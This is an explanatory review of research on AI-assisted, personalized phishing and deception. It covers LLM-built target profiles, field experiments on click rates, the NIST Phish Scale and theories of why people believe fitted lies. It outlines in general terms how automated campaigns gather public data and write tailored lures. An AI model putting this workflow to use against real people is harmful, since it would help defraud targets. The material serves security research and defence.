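# AI-Generated Deception Tailored to a Person's Known Interests

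## What it means to fit a deception to one person

Tailored deception means matching a false message to what the sender knows about the intended reader. Confidence tricksters did this by hand long before computers, but the research took hours, so they saved it for victims worth the effort. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can write and converse. With tools, it can also search the web, so it can both look up what someone cares about and write a message to suit. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they disagree about how a well-matched message affects the reader.

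Suppose a woman rides her road bike most weekends and posts the routes online. A deceiver sends her friends a few lines and an AI-made picture, falsely claiming that she is spending the week in the Pyrenees with her cycling club. Her friends have little reason to question it, because a week in the mountains is the sort of thing she does. If the same story were about a colleague who loathes exercise, somebody would probably call to ask what was going on. The deceiver could also target the cyclist herself, with a false claim about a ride she remembers taking part in.

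Something close to the first version has happened. PetaPixel's *Photographer Uses Adobe Firefly to Fake a Vacation and Fool His Friends* (2023) describes how the photographer Dave Williams posted pictures of a trip to Finland he never took. In his own account, *A social vAIcation*, Williams explains that most of the images began as real photographs of himself, whose backgrounds he replaced with AI tools, and that he deliberately left flaws in them to see who would notice. Thousands of people saw the pictures, and one commented that an image looked fake. This does not show that the rest were fooled, since followers who doubt a holiday photograph may well scroll on without commenting. Still, few followers would stop to check a photographer's claim to have visited a photogenic country.

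Both stories are plausible, meaning that they fit what a particular person already believes about the world and their own life, whether or not they are true. If the cyclist really had spent the week at a chess tournament, her friends might doubt the truth and believe a lie about a cycling holiday. A person's prior is how probable they think something is before seeing new evidence. Her friends might put the chance that she took a cycling holiday this year at one in three, and the chance that the colleague did at one in a thousand (both figures are made up). A deceiver who knows the target can choose a lie with a higher prior, which needs less evidence to be believed.

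### Generic phishing and spear phishing

Much of the evidence on tailored deception comes from phishing, the practice of sending deceptive messages meant to make the recipient click, pay or reveal something. Generic phishing sends the same text to many people, such as a notice about an undelivered parcel sent to a million addresses in the hope that some recipients are expecting one. Spear phishing is written for one person or a small group and uses facts about them. Both need a pretext, the invented reason the message gives for making contact. In spear phishing, the pretext is based on a profile, the collected facts and guesses about a target. Tailoring, which many papers call personalization, means changing the message to fit that profile.

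*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) shows what such a profile looks like. Participants gave an affiliation and a field of work when they signed up. Starting from those two facts, an LLM with web search read public pages about each person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and wrote a profile. An abridged profile of one of the researchers has headings for interests, professional life, academic work and colleagues. The entry on interests infers from the person's publications that they are "highly likely" to care about a certain subject. Profiles mix guesses like this with facts, and a message built on a wrong guess will not fit its target. The later journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), uses "fully automated" only for campaigns in which AI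 models handle every step without human involvement, from gathering the information to sending the email and adapting the campaign.

The line between generic and spear phishing is blurry in practice. Heiding and colleagues divide phishing into three levels. At the lowest, the message has little or no tailoring, such as a request to update software that the sender doesn't know whether the recipient uses. At the middle level, the sender knows where a person works or studies, and in what subject. At the highest, the sender knows the person's latest projects, specific interests and acquaintances. The human experts in the study worked at the middle level and wrote a single email for all 25 people in their group, offering a research collaboration that would suit almost any student or academic. Even the control message, which represented ordinary phishing, mentioned a research seminar, and its readers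 were recruited in and around universities. A study of this kind that compares "generic" with "tailored" messages may therefore be comparing a little tailoring with a lot, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than if the generic message had no tailoring at all.

A message can also fit a whole category of people. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, journalists and a Harvard University researcher used chatbots to plan a simulated scam and tested it on 108 elderly volunteers. One of the emails introduced a made-up charity offering care and companionship to the old. It was aimed at their age group, so it would have suited any of the volunteers equally well. Other falsehoods fit no one in particular. OECD's *Elderly Couple Misled by AI-Generated Video Travels for Non-Existent Cable Car Ride* (2025) describes a couple who crossed Malaysia to ride a cable car that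 existed only in an AI-made video. A convincing video of a pleasant outing was enough to deceive them, though nobody had studied their tastes, so even when a deception is tailored, it may not owe its success to the tailoring.

### Interests as an attack surface

In security engineering, an attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can reach a system or a person. A company's attack surface includes its login pages, servers and the staff who open its mail, while an individual's includes every address, phone number and account through which a stranger can contact them. *Public Profiles as an Attack Surface* (Czybik, 2026), a talk on automated spear phishing, extends the idea to what people publish about themselves.

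A person's known interests belong to the attack surface in a looser sense than an email address does. They get the recipient to open a message and take it seriously, while an address only gets it delivered. The cyclist deletes an invitation to a golf tournament without reading it, but a note about a mountain ride gets her attention even from a sender she has never heard of. Each interest she shows in public gives strangers another subject they can use to get her attention. The comparison with software is imperfect, because an engineer who finds a hole in a program can close it, while the cyclist is not going to give up cycling. She can only limit how much of it strangers see.

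The address a deception is sent to can often also lead to the personal material used to tailor it. In a field experiment reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) searched for participants' email addresses and built the tailored messages from the results. An attacker can also start with only a name, and may find material the target doesn't remember is online. For Which?'s *4 ways you can avoid being the victim of a spear-phishing scam*, the writer Tali Ramsey asked Jake Moore, of the security firm Eset, to target her, and gave him only her name. Moore found social media accounts, two email addresses and a website that Ramsey had completely forgotten.

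A small amount of public social media activity is enough for AI models to extract a target's interests, according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*. Help Net Security's *Public Instagram posts provide raw material for AI phishing campaigns* reports that five LLMs in that research wrote about 18,000 emails from the public Instagram activity of 200 users, or roughly 90 per user. Many of the emails mentioned birthdays, travel, hobbies, local events or relationships.

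### Interests, circumstances and relationships

That list mixes together details that do different work in a deception, and it helps to separate three kinds of fit.

A message fits someone's interests when it concerns something they care about, as the Pyrenees story does. WIRED's *5 AI Models Tried to Scam Me* describes one such message, written by AI. It complimented a reporter on a newsletter about AI, named a topic he had recently covered, and asked him to help test a project in the same area. People's interests are easy to discover because they openly share what they enjoy, and the information stays useful for years.

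Fit to circumstances means that the message suits the recipient's situation, such as a job, a current project or a house move. CivAI's *The Future of Phishing*, an online demonstration by a non-profit that educates the public about AI, lets visitors name a famous or fictional person and see how the pretext changes. A professor may get an invitation to a niche conference, an athlete the offer of a brand partnership, and a business owner a commercial opportunity. Each message is plausible because people in that position do receive such offers, whether or not they are enthusiastic about the subject. Circumstances change, though, and an attacker who relies on last year's project may expose the deception.

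A message fits a relationship when it appears to come from, or mentions, someone the recipient knows. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, the Berlin research institute's own summary of the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, opens with an email that appears to come from a colleague, with the right name and a familiar tone, about a current project. The sender relies on the trust the recipient already has in a real person. But the recipient can ask the colleague about the email, a risk the sender doesn't run in the cycling story.

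Real messages combine these kinds of tailoring. The email from the supposed colleague fits a circumstance as well as a relationship, and for a journalist who writes about AI, an interest is hard to separate from a job. This makes experiments harder to interpret. The top level of tailoring in Heiding and colleagues' scheme includes projects, interests and acquaintances together, so researchers could not tell from a high click rate at that level which of them had persuaded people to click.

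### Deception and persuasion

*AI deception* sets out the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief while knowing or believing it to be false. Philosophers find this definition awkward for AI because it is far from clear that an LLM intends or believes anything. This is less of a problem for phishing, because whoever set up the campaign wants the recipients to be wrong about who is writing to them, and that person's intention is enough, whether or not the model has any. The Malaysian cable car video is a less obvious case, because if its maker meant it as entertainment, nobody intended the false belief that the couple acquired.

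Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone thinks or does, and it can rely entirely on true claims. Suppose a political campaign learns of the cyclist's hobby and sends her a leaflet about its candidate's real plan for bicycle lanes. This is microtargeting, the tailoring of political or commercial messages to a recipient's traits. The leaflet uses the same fact about her as the Pyrenees story, but it leaves her with no false belief.

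The distinction matters because many of the trials that bear on tailoring are trials of persuasion. In a persuasion trial, tailoring mostly affects which argument the reader gets. In a phishing message, it also supports the sender's cover story, since someone who knows about your project seems less like a stranger. Most of the statements in a well-tailored phishing email may be true. WIRED's reporter does write the newsletter that the message praised, but the message was false about who had sent it and why. A finding that tailored arguments barely move opinion therefore doesn't settle whether tailored cover stories work, or vice versa.

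### What the studies measure

Researchers have used at least five measures. The most direct one for phishing is the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a message. In Heiding and colleagues' study, each recipient had a unique link, and a server logged every visit before sending the visitor on to a survey. A click is observed behavior, but it does not establish belief, because people also click out of curiosity. Nor does it measure the harm, which usually comes when the victim types in a password or sends money. The setting can also affect the click rate. These participants had agreed to receive what the sign-up form described as targeted marketing emails and learned the real purpose only afterwards, so some of them may have opened a link they would ordinarily have ignored.

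Other studies show people a message and ask whether they would click. This click intention is weaker evidence than an actual click, because respondents read the message more closely than most people read their email and may want to appear careful. Ratings of how convincing or accurate a message seems have the same weakness and are further removed from action, since a reader can find an email credible and still not want to answer it. Persuasion trials usually measure changes of opinion, either by asking about an issue before and after the message or by comparing readers with a group that did not see it. A few record donations. A donation is a stronger test than a click because it costs the donor money, but the donor may have been responding to an honest appeal.

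The units alone make it hard to compare the size of these effects across studies. Suppose that tailoring raises the click rate on a phishing email from 1% to 3% and, in another study, raises support for a policy from 40% to 42%. Both are rises of two percentage points, but the click rate has tripled while support has grown by one twentieth. If one study reports that its result "tripled" and the other reports a rise of "two points", readers will see a contrast that is largely due to the different starting rates. Even when the units match, the outcomes are different in kind, because a click takes a second and commits the recipient to very little, whereas a political opinion may have decades of habit behind it.

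### Three views of how much tailoring matters

Some hold that a person is far more likely to fall for a message matched to their life than for a generic one. The experiment by Czybik and colleagues is a leading piece of evidence for this view. Others, drawing mainly on persuasion trials, hold that tailoring adds little to a message that is already well written. A third view is that the main change is in the cost of tailoring. CivAI argues that criminals used to save careful messages for a few important targets and can now afford to send them to everyone. This view is compatible with either of the first two, but the harm that cheap tailoring can do depends on which of them is right.

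## Why a false story that matches someone's life is believed

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, shows how much less evidence the cyclist's friends need for the Pyrenees story than for the same story about the colleague who loathes exercise. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The made-up priors of one in three for the cyclist's trip and one in a thousand for the colleague's are odds of 1 to 2 and 1 to 999. Suppose a holiday picture is 20 times as likely to appear if the holiday is real than if it is not (another invented number). Multiplying the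 odds by 20 raises the cyclist's trip to 10 to 1, or about 91%, but the colleague's to only about 2%. The deceiver would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 10,000 to raise the colleague's trip to 10 to 1.

### A personal detail as evidence about the sender

Fit works differently when the deceiver writes to the cyclist herself. A stranger's email mentions cycling, and she has to decide whether it is genuine. The numbers in this example are invented. She gets four genuine messages from strangers for each deceptive one, so before she reads a message, the odds that it is genuine are 4 to 1. Cycling comes up in 5% of genuine messages, 0.1% of generic deceptive messages and 50% of tailored ones.

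If she expects only generic attacks, the likelihood ratio is 5% divided by 0.1%, which is 50. Her odds become 200 to 1, so she thinks the message is 99.5% likely to be genuine. But if deceivers in fact tailor every message, the ratio is 5% divided by 50%, or 0.1, and the right odds are 0.4 to 1, about 29%. The mention of cycling now counts against the sender, because deceivers bring up her hobby ten times as often as honest strangers do. Between these extremes, the answer depends on how many of their messages deceivers tailor:

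| Share of deceptive messages that senders tailor | Deceptive messages that mention cycling | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the message is genuine | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 50 | 200 to 1 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 8.3 | 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 5.09% | 0.98 | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
| All | 50% | 0.1 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |

At one in ten, deceivers as a group mention cycling about as often as honest strangers do, so the detail is almost no evidence either way. The probability stays at about 80%, where it was before she read the message.

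A personal detail was evidence of honesty only while it was hard for a stranger to obtain, because few deceivers took the trouble. The cyclist can reason correctly and still be wrong because her estimate of the frequency of tailored deception is a few years out of date. She has little chance to correct it, since she seldom learns which of the messages she ignored were deceptive. The example also keeps the starting odds fixed at 4 to 1, but those odds fall too if easier tailoring leads deceivers to send more messages.

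### Belief as the default

Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Otherwise, they don't even consider that it might be a lie. Levine once attributed this to lazy thinking but now considers it sensible, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time.

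Some of the support comes from experiments in which people try to tell true statements from lies. Levine's *When to believe lies* reports that across hundreds of studies, they were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They also judged statements true more often than false, even though the experimenters had told them to expect lies. People may do much worse without that warning. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* puts their accuracy close to zero for lies they hear in real time.

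On this theory, the cyclist never asks whether the message is genuine because nothing in it makes her suspicious. She doesn't treat the mention of a ride as evidence. A generic message that happens not to clash with anything in the reader's life should therefore work nearly as well as one written for her.

Even a trigger for suspicion doesn't always make people doubt what they are told. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, participants judged statements about sexual harassment, and most of those given no background information believed all three statements. Information suggesting a motive to lie made people more doubtful, but not when the statement was high-quality. A well-constructed deceptive message might likewise be believed despite some suspicion, although an accusation of harassment is very different from an email about a bike ride.

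Street (2015) points out in *ALIED* that truth-default theory is hard to test. Its list of triggers for disbelief is open-ended, so whenever somebody disbelieves a statement, a defender of the theory can say that there must have been a trigger. Street proposes instead that people make an informed guess. When the statement itself offers little to go on, they rely on how often people lie in that kind of situation. Police officers, for example, lean towards disbelief because they expect suspects to lie. People can also disbelieve as quickly as they believe, which is hard to explain if belief is a fixed default.

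Street's account is close to the Bayesian one. Knowledge of the situation acts as the prior, and the features of the particular statement supply the likelihood ratio. He adds that an informed guess is accurate only if the world is as the person thinks it is. The cyclist who expects only generic attacks is making an informed guess from outdated knowledge.

Knowing a subject well can also protect the target. Levine argues in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022) that plausibility depends on what the person judging the message knows and changes as they learn more. A keen cyclist who knows that a certain mountain pass is still closed in April may notice a mistake that her friends would miss.

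### Attention and habit

In dual-process models of persuasion, people can process a message in two ways. In heuristic processing, they make a snap judgment using a rule of thumb, such as "it has my name on it, so it's for me". In systematic processing, they think about what the message says.

Under these models, tailoring can make a reader either less careful or more careful. A message that fits the reader's life may look so ordinary that they only glance at it. But people also tend to think harder about things that matter to them, so the cyclist might read a message about cycling closely enough to spot its flaws.

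Arun Vishwanath, who studies online deception, adds habit to this explanation. His Suspicion, Cognition and Automaticity Model traces suspicion to a person's email habits, the two kinds of processing, and their beliefs about how risky it is to act online, according to University at Buffalo's *Breakthrough in cybersecurity is no phish story* (2016). Someone who checks email constantly and feels that it is basically safe may click before becoming suspicious. The abstract of *Suspicion, Cognition, and Automaticity Model of Phishing Susceptibility*, the paper that introduced the model, notes that the effect of training weakens because people soon return to their usual patterns of email use.

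Vishwanath tested the role of habit with a simulated phishing attack. In *Examining the Distinct Antecedents of E-Mail Habits* (2015), he reports that systematic processing reduced people's susceptibility only slightly, whereas heuristic processing and email habits together made them about four times as likely to become victims. If that is right, many clicks happen out of habit, without any belief about the message. Who receives a message should then matter more than how well it fits them, and tailoring should make the least difference to those who click most automatically.

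### Why staff at one institute clicked

For years, a security officer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had been sending simulated phishing emails to a unit of about 70 staff. Greene, Steves and colleagues report in *User Context* (2018) that click rates in the first 12 exercises ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%, and nobody could explain the variation. For three more exercises in 2016, NIST researchers therefore surveyed both those who had clicked and those who hadn't.

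In exercises that sent staff fake emails, 20.5% clicked on one about an unpaid invoice, 11.6% on a voicemail notice and 9.1% on an order confirmation. Everyone in an exercise got the same email apart from the recipient's name, so the wording alone couldn't explain why only some people clicked. People mostly gave reasons related to their own work. Several of those who opened the invoice handled payments, and one had spoken the day before to a new employee in accounts payable. People with no purchasing authority wondered why anyone would send them a bill. One person clicked on the voicemail notice after just missing a call, while others saw that the message light on their phone was off.

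Clickers and non-clickers also drew different conclusions from the same features. The invoice appeared to come from a colleague at NIST, which reassured the clickers. Several non-clickers looked the colleague up in the staff directory and found no such person. Others noticed that the attachment, described as a Word document, was a zip file. The clickers had worried about missing a payment or ignoring a legitimate request, while the non-clickers had worried about viruses. Greene and colleagues conclude that people read less deeply when a premise fits their work. In terms of the dual-process models, a fitting premise led to a quick look rather than close reading, at least for routine office mail.

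The earlier exercises seemed to follow the same pattern. The email with the 49.3% click rate imitated a real spear phishing attack that had just hit the organization, and one with a 43.8% rate accused staff of breaking an internet policy they knew about. The lowest rate, 1.6%, is weak evidence about fit because the spam filter had probably hidden that email from most people. The researchers also knew the click rates before they judged how well each premise had fitted, which makes it easy to see a match between the two.

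The surveys are also limited because only 22 clickers answered them across the three exercises, and people who have just failed a test may look for a respectable reason for clicking. Other studies have found such explanations hard to interpret. In *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues asked 112 participants why they had or hadn't clicked. The answers often contradicted each other, with some participants drawn in by what had put others off.

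### The Phish Scale

The NIST work led to a method for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect. In *A Phish Scale*, Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) argued that organizations should expect click rates to vary with this difficulty. A high click rate may mean that the email was hard to detect, not that staff have become careless.

A rater applying the scale first counts the cues that could give the email away (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023, *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*). There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, generic greetings and threatening language. Up to eight cues count as "few", nine to 14 as "some", and 15 or more as "many".

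The rater then scores premise alignment, NIST's term for how closely the email's story matches the recipients' work roles or responsibilities. When the match is strong, Dawkins and Jacobs note, the email is close to spear phishing. The score has five elements, each of which gets an even number from 0 to 8:

- how well the email mimics a workplace process
- how relevant it is to the recipients' work
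- how well it fits other current events, inside or outside the workplace
- how much it makes people worry about not clicking
- how much training or warning the recipients have had

The rater adds the other scores and subtracts the training score, for a total between −8 and 32. A total of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

In an invented example, an email about an unpaid invoice sent to a finance department scores 6 for process, 8 for relevance, 4 for events and 6 for worry, minus 4 for training, for a strong total of 20. For laboratory technicians who never handle bills, the scores might be 2, 0, 4 and 2, minus 4 for training, for a weak total of 4. If the email has few cues, its rating on the scale is "very difficult" to detect for the finance staff and "moderately difficult" for the technicians. NIST's training slides also show difficulty ranging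 from "least" to "very" depending on the job family.

Premise alignment is a useful measure, but it reflects more than plausibility. It also counts worry about not clicking, which is a form of pressure, and training, which is a fact about the readers, so two equally plausible emails can get different scores. The scale also mainly measures relevance to a person's job, although NIST says in a public summary of its research that a phishing email is harder to recognize the more relevant it seems to a person's life or job. A note about a mountain ride, sent to the cyclist at her office, would get almost nothing for process or relevance. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues use a broader idea, compatibility, which covers interests and life events as well as work routines.

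Another oddity is that mimicking a work process raises an email's premise alignment, which makes the email harder to detect, but also counts as a cue, which makes it easier to detect.

The scale predicts clicks. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned one of 19 simulated phishing emails to each of 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, which Rozema and Davis attribute to clicks being rare overall. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024), in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, also found that the scale's ratings closely matched click rates at a university.

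Neither result shows how much of the effect is due to fit. In the experiment by Rozema and Davis, the hard emails had fewer cues and higher alignment than the easy ones, so the doubling of the click rate could come from better-made emails, better-fitting stories or both. To separate them, researchers would have to send polished emails that don't fit and clumsy ones that do.

AI makes that question more pressing. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, reports that LLMs can avoid obvious spelling and grammar mistakes. Rozema and Davis doubt that the scale will remain useful for messages without the traditional flaws. Some cues, such as a suspicious link or attachment, don't depend on the quality of the prose. But if most AI-written emails are rated as having "few" cues, the scale can distinguish them only by premise alignment.

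### How to tell the explanations apart

People rarely compute odds, so Bayes' rule can't literally describe what happens when someone opens an email, but it may still predict the outcome. *When THUNCing Trumps Thinking* (Lewandowsky, Lloyd and Brophy, 2018) cites research in which people's estimates closely followed real-world statistics, even on remote subjects such as how long Egyptian pharaohs reigned. The cyclist may trust notes about her hobby because, over the years, such notes have nearly always been honest. She would then act as if she had done the calculation, and would be slow to adjust when such notes became less reliable.

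Clicks made out of habit, without any belief, are a bigger problem for the Bayesian account. The NIST surveys suggest that belief plays a part, since many of the people who clicked had work-related reasons to expect the message. But they gave these reasons afterwards, so some may have clicked first and thought of a reason later.

A useful test would be to warn people that strangers can now easily look up their hobbies. On the Bayesian account, this should reduce trust mainly in messages that mention a hobby. With the invented numbers, if a reader learns that deceivers tailor one in ten of their messages, her trust in the email about cycling should fall from 99.5% to 80%, while her trust in an email that doesn't mention cycling should stay at about 80%. On truth-default theory, the warning could make her doubt both emails, because it brings deception to mind. If she responds out of habit,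 the warning should make little difference once she is back in her routine. The test should also count the honest messages people reject, since Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe an experiment in which distrust made people worse at judging both truths and lies.

Researchers could also compare a message that fits the reader's life with a neutral one and one that clashes with it. A Bayesian reader who expects only generic attacks should trust the fitting message most. If truth-default theory is right, readers should trust the fitting and neutral messages about equally and the clashing one less. If habit plays a large role, trust should differ little between the messages and a lot between people. Most phishing experiments compare only a tailored message with a generic one. When the tailored message fools more people, the personal detail may have made it more convincing, or the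 generic message may have clashed with something in the reader's life and made them suspicious.

A deliberate mistake in the message would help test the dual-process models. If readers miss the mistake more often when the story fits their lives, the fit is making them less attentive. If they catch it more often, their interest in the subject is making them read more carefully.

What people do after the click also matters, because someone who clicked automatically may stop when the next page asks for a password, while someone who believed the story has a reason to carry on. These tests would have to take place in people's ordinary inboxes. Vishwanath points out in the University at Buffalo account that people in a laboratory know they are supposed to look for phishing and are far more suspicious than they would be at their own desks.

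## The view that personal fit makes deception far more effective

Many security researchers believe that a phishing email built on facts about its recipient succeeds several times as often as a generic one. BIFOLD argues that personalized phishing was always "the most effective kind, and the most expensive to produce", and that AI removes the cost.

Czybik and colleagues support the claim about effectiveness by citing the security company Barracuda Networks, which links 66% of data breaches to spear phishing, even though these emails make up only 0.1% of phishing emails. This is weak evidence about tailoring, because an attacker who writes to one person by hand has probably picked someone with valuable access and may keep trying after a failure. To measure the effect of tailoring itself, researchers have to send tailored and generic emails to similar people and compare the results.

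### The experiment at TU Braunschweig

Czybik and colleagues ran a large comparison of this kind at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the staff training in which it regularly sends fake phishing emails. The university's administration, security office and data protection office reviewed the plans, and the staff council approved the training, which employees cannot opt out of. Employees did not give individual consent. They also could not withdraw afterwards, because the council required clicks to stay anonymous, so the researchers couldn't identify any one person's data.

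A week before the first phishing email, all participants received a message that announced the training and linked to advice on spotting phishing, but gave no date. The phishing emails went out during working hours over two weeks. Anyone who clicked reached a page explaining the exercise. A week after the last email, everyone received a message saying the exercise was over.

The researchers started by collecting 7,741 email addresses from public pages, as an attacker might. They found some by guessing addresses from common names and checking them with a search engine. Web searches for the addresses turned up public information on 4,010 people, or 52%. For most of those people, small LLMs running on the researchers' own hardware read the first five search results and wrote a profile. Some profiles mixed up people with similar names. The models then picked a suitable sender from a list of invented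 ones and wrote an email, at a cost of about three cents each. The emails were typically about conferences, collaborations or seminars. The researchers read every email before it went out and removed four with inappropriate content.

They compared these emails with three other kinds. The first was a generic email, written by a person and based on a template from earlier training, that asked staff to reset their password for the university's file-sharing service. The second was a generic email inviting everyone to a survey about communication at the university, which the researchers chose from three GPT-4o drafts. For the third, a senior researcher who knew phishing well wrote tailored emails by hand to 100 people, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing.

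The table shows the results for the emails that arrived. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts, show the range of underlying click rates reasonably consistent with each result.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, by LLMs | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4% to 11.5% |
| Tailored, by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 17% to 34% |
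| Generic, by an LLM | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.0% to 4.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 3.3% to 5.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the LLMs' tailored emails, counting all emails sent, including those that never arrived. They say that tailoring "almost triples" the click rate. According to the figures in the table, the rate was about 2.6 times as high with tailoring.

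The tailored emails beat both generic emails, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, so the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the generic text. Chance alone would produce a margin that large less than once in 100,000 tries. Better prose probably doesn't explain the result either, because the tailored emails were written by small models less capable than GPT-4o.

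### A fairer comparison

Everyone who received a tailored email had information about them online, because the models needed it to tailor the email. Most people who received a generic email had none. The two groups may differ in other ways that affect clicking. For example, more than a fifth of the LLM's generic emails to people without public information never arrived, so some of those that did may have gone to mailboxes that nobody checks.

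Czybik and colleagues foresaw this problem and also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have information online. Of the 547 whose email arrived, 32 (5.9%) clicked, compared with 3.6% of people without such information. The LLMs' tailored emails got 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic emails to this group, with a confidence interval from about 1.25 to 2.5, so tailoring still helped but did not come close to tripling the click rate. Compared with the LLM's generic email alone, the tailored emails got 1.5 times as many clicks, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment's strongest support for the view is that the emails the researcher wrote by hand got about four times as many clicks as the generic ones.

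If personal facts make an email convincing, a longer profile ought to make it more so. Czybik and colleagues sorted the people with public information into three groups by the length of their profiles, and found no such pattern:

| Length of profile | Clicked on LLMs' tailored email | Clicked on a generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
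| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

People with long profiles clicked on tailored emails only slightly more often than on generic ones. Czybik and colleagues think the models paraphrased the long profiles and lost the details that would have caught the reader's attention. Their measurements support this only weakly, since an email typically contained 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. Another possible explanation is that people with a lot of information online are often senior academics, who may get so many invitations from strangers that they ignore most of them.

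The researcher who wrote by hand had the same information and the same invented senders as the models, yet got more than twice as many clicks. Evidently, a good deal depends on how the writer uses the information. But this was one expert writing to 99 people, and another expert might have done better or worse.

The tailored and generic emails also differed in subject and sender. A conference invitation is more appealing than a request to reset a password, and many academics might open an invitation that didn't mention their research. A generic conference invitation from the same invented senders would have shown how much the personal facts added.

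### Warnings, training and spam filters

BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger than the experiment found, because the models were simple and the participants had been trained and warned. Two findings support the point about the models. In a small trial with volunteers, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the models in the experiment, and the success of the handwritten emails shows that there was room to improve.

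The point about training is less convincing. People might well click more often without training or a warning, but probably on generic emails too. In two earlier exercises at the university, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff had clicked on similar emails about passwords. Many participants had therefore seen password phishing before, while an invitation related to their own research was new to them. Such training could make generic phishing look less effective than it is elsewhere, and so exaggerate the advantage of tailoring.

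The researchers also arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through, which an attacker couldn't count on. If filters stopped tailored emails more often than generic ones, the advantage tailored emails have once delivered would mean little. The university's filter seems unlikely to have done this, since it flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

Since the links led only to a training page, the results can't show how many people would have gone on to enter a password.

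### From 12% to 54% in a smaller study

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, reports a much larger gap. The researchers randomly divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for the control email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that two of the researchers checked and sometimes corrected.

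Each group had only about 25 people, so the control email's 12% click rate represents three clicks. The confidence interval runs from about 4% to 29% for the control email and from 35% to 71% for the fully automated ones. The AI emails almost certainly did better than the control, but the groups were too small to estimate the difference precisely.

The study also cannot show how much of the gap comes from tailoring. The control email, which the researchers adapted from real spam, offered a research workshop that charged a fee. The experts' email invited recipients to join a research project. It appeared to come from an esteemed researcher at a top university, gave a deadline and hinted that places were limited. The emails differed in writing quality, sender and offer as well as in tailoring, and any of those other differences could have raised the click rate.

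The experts' email is the best clue to what tailoring added. It had a respectable sender and an attractive offer, and only the recipient's name changed from person to person, yet it did as well as the emails the AI wrote from detailed research on each recipient. With groups this small, though, individual tailoring could still have added or taken away 25 points or more.

A formatting mistake makes the experts' result even less certain. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link ran on to the end of the message instead of covering a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. The difference may be due to chance, but without the faulty emails the experts' click rate would have been 38%.

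Heiding and colleagues argue that one email could suit the whole group only because everyone in it was a student or researcher. In a company with engineers, lawyers and cleaners, the experts would have to write several versions, while the AI could write to each person separately at little extra cost. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

In a follow-up survey, about 40% of respondents in the two AI groups said the tailoring had made them trust the email more, compared with about 20% in the experts' group and nobody in the control group. Respondents to the survey in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) also found the most heavily tailored messages more convincing than the least tailored.

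But participants had signed up for targeted emails, so they expected one about their own field, not an advertisement for a paid workshop. People outside the study wouldn't have this extra reason to trust a tailored email.

An earlier experiment by Heiding and colleagues, with 112 participants, is mainly useful for showing how quickly the models improved. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails by GPT-4 with emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of principles for making phishing credible and relevant, and also tested a combination of the two. According to Czybik and colleagues, the LLM's emails reached click rates of up to 44%, while those by people reached up to 79%. In the later 101-person study, AI did as well as the experts. That study's researchers also judged that 71% of the newer AI emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of those from 2023.

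Czybik and colleagues list that earlier experiment as generic phishing, while Heiding and colleagues describe it as semi-personalized, so the two teams' comparisons with "generic" phishing may not be comparable.

### Messages from a friend

The best-known evidence for this view predates LLMs. In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected information about friendships from social networking sites and used it to deceive Indiana University students aged 18 to 24 (*Social Phishing*, 2005). The students received an email that appeared to come from a friend and linked to a page asking for their university password. A control group got the same message from an invented person with a university address.

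Of the 487 students whose email seemed to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, with a confidence interval of 68% to 76%. In the control group, 15 of 94 (16%) did so, with an interval of 9% to 23%. Using a friend's name multiplied the success rate by 4.5.

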